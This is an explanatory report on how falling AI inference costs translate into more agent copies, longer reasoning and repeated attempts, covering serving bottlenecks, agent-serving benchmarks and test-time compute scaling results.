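# How cheaper AI inference is spent on longer reasoning, more attempts and more AI researchers

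## What it means for inference to get cheaper

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, as opposed to training it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often a word or part of a word. The investment firm BOND, citing OpenAI, equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words. Developers run inference on specialized chips in data centers, and much of the cost depends on how many tokens each chip can produce in an hour. When inference gets cheaper, a company can use the same chips to let a model reason longer about a problem, let it make several attempts, or run more AI agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Some agents do AI research, so the cost of inference affects how fast AI itself improves.

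A developer trains a model once and can then run it many times. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on tens of thousands of chips, but a running instance needs only a few dozen. Each instance serves many sessions at once. From here on, "copy" means one session of a model that runs continuously on its own task. If the model stays the same, twice as many inference chips will run twice as many copies.

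Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, for example, counts roughly 800,000 Google TPU chips shipped in one quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. A fixed fleet is a stock of chips that an analyst holds constant to distinguish what a company gains through efficiency from what it gains by buying more chips. No leading developer's fleet is fixed in practice, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

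### Three kinds of saving

"Cheaper inference" can refer to three different things, and only some of them let a company run more copies of its best model.

One way inference gets cheaper is serving engineering, which gets more tokens out of the same model on the same chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, and the system keeps those that match what the large model would have written. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the gain in throughput (total tokens per second across all requests) at 1.6 to 2 times.

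Serving efficiency is the number of tokens of a given model that a chip produces in an hour, at a given speed for each user and a given context length (the amount of text the model must take into account). These conditions greatly affect the result. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce at the end of 2025 if all of them served Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the estimate was about 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, it was 500 million, one-fortieth as many, because the chips must first process the longer input (prefill) and then reread a stored record of it (the KV cache) for every token they write (decode).

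Better chips also make inference cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as it did a year earlier. The gain can be larger for inference, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on arithmetic, memory and links. Li used the resulting index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips as well as in their quality. The gap between them shows why H100-equivalents, which count only processing power, can understate how many agents a newer fleet can run.

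The remaining kind of saving comes from the model. A smaller or better-trained model reaches the score of an older one with less computation per answer. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, because every later use of it will then cost less. Epoch AI describes the trade with a simple formula:

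output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

Here *I* is the compute spent on running the model, *T* is the compute spent on training it, and *c* measures how well training substitutes for inference. Epoch AI roughly estimates *c* at 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, using ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same output to a tenth. This tradeoff typically holds only over a few factors of ten.

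Serving engineering is the most direct way for a frontier lab to run more copies of its best model. If the lab doubles serving efficiency, it can run twice as many copies at the same speed on chips it already owns. Better chips also help, but only after the lab has bought and installed them. A cheaper model gives the lab many more workers about as able as an earlier best model, but doesn't change how many copies of the newest one it can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could support about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones.

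Cheaper agents are still useful because a lab can give them the routine parts of a project and keep the best model for the hard parts. How much this helps depends on whether the work needs ability that only the newest model has, and the number of agents doesn't measure that.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI written with Luke Emberson, found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of its starting level (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

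*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price at which AI models can reach a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) at each date. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctorate-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

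Rates of decline vary widely around the average. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. It also falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it alone offers that level, and that competitors and better technology then bring the price down.

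Other researchers find slower declines. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a decline of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu's index tracks the price per token across the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman and Emberson track the lowest cost of reaching a given score, counting every token used. Zhu says the available data on cost per task cover too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman and Emberson's result.

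The 13-fold figure does not measure the yearly growth in the number of copies a lab can run, for several reasons.

GPT-5.6 Luna is a different model from o3, not a cheaper way of running it. Zhu tracked each model's own list price from month to month and found a fall of only about 7% a year. The whole 40% decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found only one proprietary model in their data whose token price changed. But a company that halves its serving cost may leave its list price alone and keep the difference, so a flat price does not prove that serving became no more efficient. We can therefore infer little about serving efficiency from the measured fall in prices.

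The best model also tends to cost more to use than the best model before it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, summarized the Epoch AI result as "Smarter and cheaper", which is right for any fixed level of performance. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models grew larger and reasoned for longer. In their hypothetical example, the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did. A lab that moves its agents to such a model may end up with fewer copies than it had.

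Finally, part of the fall in price comes from lower profit margins, which frees no chips. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate this part by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but 4.7-fold among open-weight ones. Dividing 4.7 by 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware leaves about 3.3, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives 3.2. This factor of about 3 covers distillation, better training data and new model designs as well as any serving engineering. That suggests the yearly gain in copies of an unchanged model is far below 13-fold, though the error bars are wide and a single good year could beat the average.

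### Where the saving can go

Suppose a lab does raise its serving efficiency. What it can do with the gain follows from an identity:

fleet tokens per second = number of copies × tokens per second per copy

Epoch AI estimates that a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could produce about 400,000 output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 on requests with 8,000 tokens of input. That is enough to run about 11,000 copies of the model at once at 35 tokens per second each, a speed that users find acceptable.

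The identity counts tokens, and tokens are not finished work. For that a second line is needed:

tasks finished per hour = fleet tokens per hour ÷ tokens spent on each task

Now take a lab with 1,000 copies that each write 50 tokens per second, on tasks that need 180,000 tokens, or one hour of work. The fleet produces 50,000 tokens per second and finishes 1,000 tasks an hour. Its engineers then improve serving efficiency by a factor *g* = 2, so the same chips produce 100,000 tokens per second. The lab could use the gain in any of these ways:

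| Use of the gain | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per task | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the gain) | 1,000 | 50 | 180,000 | 1,000 |
| More copies | 2,000 | 50 | 180,000 | 2,000 |
| Faster copies | 1,000 | 100 | 180,000 | 2,000 |
| Longer reasoning | 2,000 | 50 | 360,000 | 1,000 |
| Two attempts at each task | 2,000 | 50 | 360,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers, training or experiments | 1,000 | 50 | 180,000 | 1,000 |

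More copies and faster copies finish the same number of tasks, but faster copies finish each one in half an hour. That matters when one step of a project has to wait for another. The row for faster copies is optimistic, because a machine usually produces the most total tokens when it serves many requests, each at a modest speed. A lab that wants every copy to run twice as fast will generally need more than a doubling of efficiency.

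When the lab uses cheaper inference for longer reasoning or repeated attempts, it finishes the same number of tasks as before, even though on paper it has twice as many copies. The lab hopes for better results instead. Longer reasoning may solve a problem that could not be solved with 180,000 tokens, and a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. With two attempts, the lab also needs a way to tell which one is right.

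The last row is the easiest for forecasts of AI workforces to overlook. A lab doesn't have to use the gain on its own agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the computing capacity of leading developers among research, training and inference, and when serving engineers free up chips in one use, the lab can move them to another. Customers may also absorb much of the gain, since people tend to use more of something when its price falls. If a lab splits the extra 50,000 tokens per second evenly between customers and more copies of its model, it has 1,500 copies at work, so a twofold gain in efficiency has enlarged its AI workforce by half.

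## How serving efficiency sets what a chip can run

A chip running a language model does arithmetic and moves numbers between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Whichever takes longer limits the chip's speed, and the rest of the chip sits partly idle. Much of serving engineering consists of finding work for the idle part.

### Prefill and decode

During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. For each token they compute keys and values, the numbers that let later tokens draw on earlier ones, and save them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every token it writes.

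During decode, the model writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) from memory, along with the KV cache for that request.

During prefill, the chips read the weights once for thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, each reading yields only one token per request, so the chips mostly wait for memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second, therefore limits decode speed.

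Batching eases the problem. A machine that serves 100 requests together reads the weights once to write a token for each of them, so each request accounts for a hundredth of that reading. But each request usually has its own text and needs its own KV cache. A large batch therefore reduces each request's share of the weight reading to almost nothing, without reducing the amount of cache the machine must read for each request.

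Epoch AI uses a simple rule to estimate how long a stage takes:

time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

The rule doesn't add the two times together because chips can do both kinds of work at once, such as loading the weights for the model's next layer while computing the current one. Often one of the two times is also so much longer that adding the other would change little.

### A worked example

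Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has about 1 trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for each token. In theory, the rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. It has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can read 576 terabytes per second from it. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and *B* is the number of requests in the batch.

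In prefill, each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for the whole input, which the rack can do in about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Moving the data takes far less time per request, because the rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights, stored at half a byte each, in 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch. Writing a 280-megabyte cache for each request adds almost no time.

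In decode, the rack has to read those 500 gigabytes again for each of the 1,000 output tokens. That takes 868 milliseconds in total, regardless of batch size. Reading the caches and doing the arithmetic each take about 0.5 milliseconds per request. Decode therefore takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, and memory limits it at every batch size because the reads always take longer than the arithmetic.

A server doesn't have to finish one stage before it starts the other. With chunked prefill, it splits the input of waiting requests into pieces and processes them while decode is waiting for memory. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of two totals:

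compute time = 1.5*B* ms

data-movement time = 869 + 0.5*B* ms

Throughput follows from dividing the 1,000*B* output tokens by the larger time:

| Requests in the batch | Compute time (ms) | Data-movement time (ms) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 |

Throughput rises with the batch size until the two times are equal, at about 870 requests. Beyond that, arithmetic limits throughput, and extra requests divide the same total among more users, so each gets a slower response. A rack can therefore run the 11,000 copies mentioned earlier, but it produces no more tokens in total than it would with about 870.

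The crossover is less certain than the formula makes it look. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic in decode, which would move the crossover to about 1,090 requests.

### From one rack to the world's chips

Real chips fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public database that the research firm SemiAnalysis maintains. The tests used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to one another.

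These corrections reduce the estimate for a rack from about 640,000 output tokens per second to the 400,000 given earlier. Most of the drop comes from the 65% correction for arithmetic, which alone gives 416,000. Better code for the same model on the same rack could therefore raise throughput by about 60% at most.

The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Before calibration, the formulas overestimated measured throughput fivefold on average, although the error was smaller at high throughput. The largest test systems also had far fewer chips than a full rack.

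To estimate a world total, Epoch AI counted about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, all sold by the end of 2025. Together they held roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The table adds a middle case, and an average per rack, to the totals given earlier:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Average per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 420,000 |
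| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 125,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 10,000 |

Increasing the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, about three times the length, cuts output by about the same factor. Increasing it from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, five times the length, cuts output twelvefold. Output falls faster at longer lengths because every token has to draw on all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length. Longer inputs also let a smaller batch use up the rack's arithmetic capacity. At 25,000 tokens, 130 requests are enough, instead of 870.

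These totals are for one model, Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses from prices that it is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the same racks would produce fewer tokens with GPT-5.5.

### Which bottleneck each technique relieves

The arithmetic above shows why a technique that greatly speeds up one stage can do much less for the total.

Chunked prefill helps most when arithmetic and data movement take about the same time. In the example, running prefill and decode one after the other would take about 2.2 seconds for a batch of 870 requests. Overlapping them cuts this to 1.3 seconds, which makes the rack 1.7 times as productive. With 100 requests, the rack is only about 1.1 times as productive, because there is little prefill work to fit into the idle time. The overlap is also less effective for attention than for the rest of the model, which matters more as inputs grow.

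Speculative decoding reduces the demand on memory bandwidth because the large model reads its weights once for several guessed tokens instead of once for each. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decode throughput at a given batch size. But they don't speed up prefill, so total throughput improves by only 1.6 to 2 times. If decode takes 75 of every 100 seconds, tripling its speed cuts that to 25. Prefill still takes the other 25, so the work takes 50 seconds and throughput doubles.

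Once arithmetic is the limit, speculative decoding can't raise throughput further, because checking the guesses takes arithmetic too. But it lets a rack reach its maximum throughput with fewer requests. By the formulas above, cutting memory reads to a third would move the crossover from 870 requests to about 220.

Lower precision speeds up both stages. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, says a chip's arithmetic speed generally doubles each time the bits per number are halved. The weights also take up half as much memory, and the chips can read them in half the time. If Kimi K2.6 had 8-bit weights instead of 4-bit ones, reading them 1,000 times would take about 1.7 seconds instead of 0.87, and the arithmetic for the weights in prefill would take 1.4 milliseconds per request instead of 0.7. Attention in the example already runs at 8 bits, so it would take the same time. Lower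 precision can make the model's answers worse, so a fair comparison of serving speeds has to check answer quality too.

Compressing the cache reduces both the memory it takes up and the bandwidth needed to read it. Kimi K2.6 uses a method called multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token's keys and values instead of the full set. Epoch AI estimates that, with this method, attention takes three to four times as many operations per token during decode as it would in a conventional model of the same shape. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile in decode, because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle while data is read from memory.

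Qwen3.5, a newer Chinese open-weight model, goes further by replacing ordinary attention in some layers with a method whose memory needs stay roughly constant as the text gets longer. Software changes can also save space. A change to LMCache, a program that manages KV caches, cut the storage per token for one version of DeepSeek V4 almost twentyfold by keeping only the parts of the cache that the model would need again.

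### Why agents are harder to serve than chat

A chat request is often short and self-contained, but an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one session, and each call includes nearly all of the session so far: instructions, files, command results and the agent's own output. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

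Most of the input on each call is the same as on the previous call, so a server that still has the KV cache can skip reprocessing that part. If the server finds 95% of the input in its cache, it processes only about 7,000 tokens instead of 142,000. Quilici and colleagues report a hit rate above 95% for one improved system handling 14 requests at once, some with contexts of up to a million tokens.

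Epoch AI's estimate of 500 million tokens per second leaves out this saving because it treats every request as a single exchange, with all 128,000 input tokens new to the server. For agents with good cache reuse, the same chips can probably handle well over 500 million tokens per second. The size of the increase depends on whether the caches fit in memory.

In the example, Kimi K2.6 used 280 megabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens, so a session with 142,000 tokens would need about 5 gigabytes. After loading the weights, a GB200 rack has about 12.9 terabytes left, enough for roughly 2,600 such sessions, less than a quarter of the 11,000 copies it can run on short requests. The rack would hold fewer sessions if the model's cache were less compact.

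Agents also use memory between model calls, because their cache has to be kept somewhere while they wait. In the SemiAnalysis data, the median pause between calls, mostly for running tools, was 3.84 seconds. At 35 tokens per second, writing 444 tokens takes about 13 seconds, so a typical agent spends nearly a quarter of each cycle paused.

The server can keep the cache in the chips' fast memory, move it to the host computer's slower but more plentiful memory, or delete it and recompute it later. Quilici and colleagues report that, on one system, reloading a 32,000-token cache from host memory took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. For long texts, moving the cache is therefore usually better than deleting and recomputing it.

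AI research may make this problem worse. Only about 10% of the pauses in the SemiAnalysis data lasted more than a minute, but an agent that has started a training run may wait for hours. Anthropic keeps a cache for only 5 minutes by default. After a longer wait, the first call will generally be expensive unless the lab has stored the cache somewhere cheaper.

Many agents also start subagents, which work on parts of a task with a fresh context. Subagents appeared in 44% of the sessions, and those sessions had a median of four. Because subagents arrive in bursts and need a full prefill, they can slow down other users' requests or push the main agent's cache out of memory.

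### What the agent benchmarks found

Older hardware tests send requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Two benchmarks from 2026 simulate working agents instead.

AgentX measures how well a system can serve agents by replaying 393 Claude Code sessions. To protect its staff's privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the original text with synthetic tokens but kept the lengths, pauses, subagents and repeated passages. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that each simulated agent sends its next request only after the earlier work it depends on has finished. The benchmark runs more and more agents at once and records how total throughput and the speed for each agent change. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* adds that the synthetic text makes the benchmark useless for judging the quality of a model's work.

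The results show that more memory lets a server keep more of its agents' input in cache. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on similar servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. The B300 has 50% more fast memory. With 384 agents at once, the B300 server found 91% of the input it needed in fast memory. With 196 agents, the B200 server found 73% there and nearly another 20% in host memory. The B300 had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, compared with 22 million on the B200. Cache space almost doubled because the model's weights take up the same amount of space on both, which leaves all the extra memory for the cache.

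Throughput also depends on which chips a request is sent to. In one setup for another model, MiniMax M3, each group of chips kept its own part of the cache, and a returning session that landed on the wrong group had to process its input again. With 32 agents, only 28.8% of the input was in the cache, when 96% could have been. With 40 agents, this setup had 0.6 times the throughput of a simpler one on the same type of chip.

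Software changes produced large gains on unchanged hardware. For DeepSeek V4, moving caches to host memory instead of recomputing them raised output by 81.7%. Making a server alternate more evenly between prefill and decode raised output by 141%, but it also increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That may be acceptable for an agent working overnight, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot to start replying.

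These gains came from different systems and can't be multiplied together. Some came from fixing serious faults, such as one that made AMD's ATOM software discard useful caches after finding them. That fix raised its hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45%. A lab whose software already worked well would gain much less. Still, Quilici and colleagues credit the benchmark with prompting more than 50 such changes within months, which suggests that publicly available serving software was poorly adapted to agents until recently. The leading labs' private systems may have been better.

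The other benchmark measures more directly how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that adds agents until a system misses its targets for speed and waiting time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent, and the first token must arrive within 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively in at least 95% of requests. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt, since electricity limits how many chips a company can run.

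Artificial Analysis found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run many more agents per chip and per megawatt than the previous generation, Hopper. Full racks did better than single servers, and software settings also affected the results significantly. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Nvidia supplied tuned settings for its newest systems, while Artificial Analysis prepared the settings for Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X and thinks they may have more room to improve. The power figures cover only the chips and their memory, leaving out cooling and networking.

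AgentX's results for racks are less consistent. For MiniMax M3, single servers with B200 or B300 chips delivered more throughput per dollar than full racks. Quilici and colleagues attribute this partly to a bottleneck in the software that directs requests and partly to a lack of well-tuned code for spreading this model over many chips. The best hardware for agents therefore depends on the model and on how mature its software is.

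The typical agent request also differs between the two benchmarks. AA-AgentPerf uses sessions in which agents fix problems in public code, and its requests have a mean of about 27,000 input tokens and a maximum of about 131,000. The median in AgentX is about five times that mean. A count of agents per chip from one benchmark therefore can't simply be substituted for a count from the other. Neither benchmark covers agents that run long experiments.

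### How fast capacity for agents is growing

The balance of arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity that agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's design (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026). The capacity to run agents therefore doesn't necessarily grow in step with processing power.

Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold by Li's figures, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times (4.6 / 2.6) as much agent work as a year earlier.

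An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from May 2026, was lower. Epoch estimated that the world's computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and that capacity to serve a fixed model at a fixed context length would grow 3.4-fold, with little difference between short and long inputs. The later estimate uses a broader index, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Memory also grows unevenly from one chip to the next. A GB300 rack has about 50% more arithmetic speed and memory capacity than a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth. So it can hold caches for more agents and finish prefill faster, but it reads the weights no faster during decode. Li's index compares hardware, so the 4.6-fold growth excludes gains from better serving software, such as those AgentX prompted.

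## Longer reasoning and more attempts at one problem

When better serving software frees chips, a lab can use them to put more computation into each problem. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model does while answering. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, or by attempting the problem several times from scratch so that someone can keep the best result. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 copies, both choices left the number of finished tasks unchanged, so they are worthwhile only if the results improve enough.

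### What longer reasoning buys

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can often set its length through an effort level or a token limit. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

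accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reasoning 100 times as long commonly takes a model from about 20% to 80% on tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 9 points. A lab that doubles its serving efficiency and uses all of the gain for longer reasoning therefore adds about 9 points, and it has to double its efficiency again to add another 9.

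Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on many tasks it levels off long before that. To find where, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models unusually high token limits on five benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The table compares results at the usual limit with results at the highest limit they tried. The last column divides the gain by the number of times the limit doubled.

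| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Highest limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
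| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

The gains on all five benchmarks are well below 9 points per doubling. TerminalBench scores rose little in total because the benchmark's limit increased by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring also favors long runs, because a model could submit many answers and received credit for its best one.

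A threefold gain in serving efficiency is 1.6 doublings, which would add about 14 points at Ord's rate but less than 6 at the FrontierMath rate.

McFadyen and colleagues kept every model at a high effort level and capped the reasoning before each step at 16,000 tokens. The extra tokens therefore went to more steps, more tool use and more revised answers. Newer models generally used them better. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off sooner than their successors. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

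Models often stop making use of their tokens before they reach the limit, and raising the limit does not help in those runs. When the models received no feedback on their answers, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept resubmitting essentially the same answer.

Long runs also cost more per token, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate the arithmetic as follows:

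operations per token ≈ 2 × (weights + 2 × layers × width × context length)

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. In a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a token takes twice as much arithmetic after 53,000 tokens as at the start, so one run of 106,000 tokens takes a third more arithmetic than two runs of 53,000.

More reasoning can lower accuracy. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise its own answers to competition mathematics problems, and it changed about 38% of its correct answers to incorrect ones. McFadyen and colleagues also saw models on HealthBench reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. They cite two studies from 2025, by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, in which longer runs hurt performance.

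### What repeated attempts buy

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 35 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give an 87% chance.

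Coverage across a whole benchmark rises more slowly than this, mainly because problems differ. The table shows three sets of 100 problems, all with an average success rate of 2%:

| Success rates in the set | 1 attempt | 35 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 problems at 2% | 2% | 51% | 87% |
| 10 problems at 11%, 90 at 1% | 2% | 37% | 67% |
| 10 problems at 20%, 90 at 0% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

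In the last set, extra attempts only solve the same ten problems again. Success rates near zero are common because every attempt comes from the same model and shares its errors. If the model lacks a crucial fact or always misreads the question, starting over doesn't help. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who explained how such differences between problems produce the slower curves that researchers see on whole benchmarks.

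In the best-known early study of coverage, Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem on grade-school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They made up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of these faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 5 percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

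Weaker models improved too. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But models in the Pythia family solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

Most of the curves roughly fit this formula, in which *a* and *b* are negative:

coverage ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

For several models, each doubling of attempts added a similar number of points over a wide range, much as doubling the reasoning length does.

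Repeated attempts also made a cheap model competitive with expensive ones. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault fixed 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lab can therefore use cheaper models for some work that seems to need its best one, if it can recognize a correct fix.

### Finding the correct attempt

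Coverage is useful only with a verifier, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Without one, the lab doesn't know which answer to use.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters on competition mathematics, where they had no automatic way to check answers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by a second model's score, and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The gain was small because a majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts.

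A verifier also has to be more accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are correct, about two thirds of the answers it accepts will be correct. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, the figure drops to one in eleven.

Software tests are also sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same code. In the programming set, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

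A verifier can help during a run as well as after it. McFadyen and colleagues told some models whether each answer was correct and did not tell others. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the models could run code to check their own work, feedback made no statistically significant difference to how many problems they eventually solved. But on TerminalBench, models with feedback made 90% of their gains within 5 submissions, compared with 14 for models without it.

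Longer reasoning can also make it easier to choose between attempts. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares a model with and without reasoning on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using the problems' public tests to choose between attempts. The chosen answers scored 12.5 points below coverage without reasoning and 3.4 points below it with reasoning.

### Splitting a budget between length and attempts

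Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best split between revising an answer and starting afresh depends on how hard the problem is for the model. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by the model's success rate. With a budget of 128 answers per problem, the model did best on easy problems when it repeatedly revised one answer. On harder problems, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better. By choosing the split for each level, the researchers could beat ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, such as 64 answers instead of 256.

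That saving does not account for the compute needed to measure difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues used 2,048 answers per problem. In practice, a lab would need to judge difficulty with much less compute.

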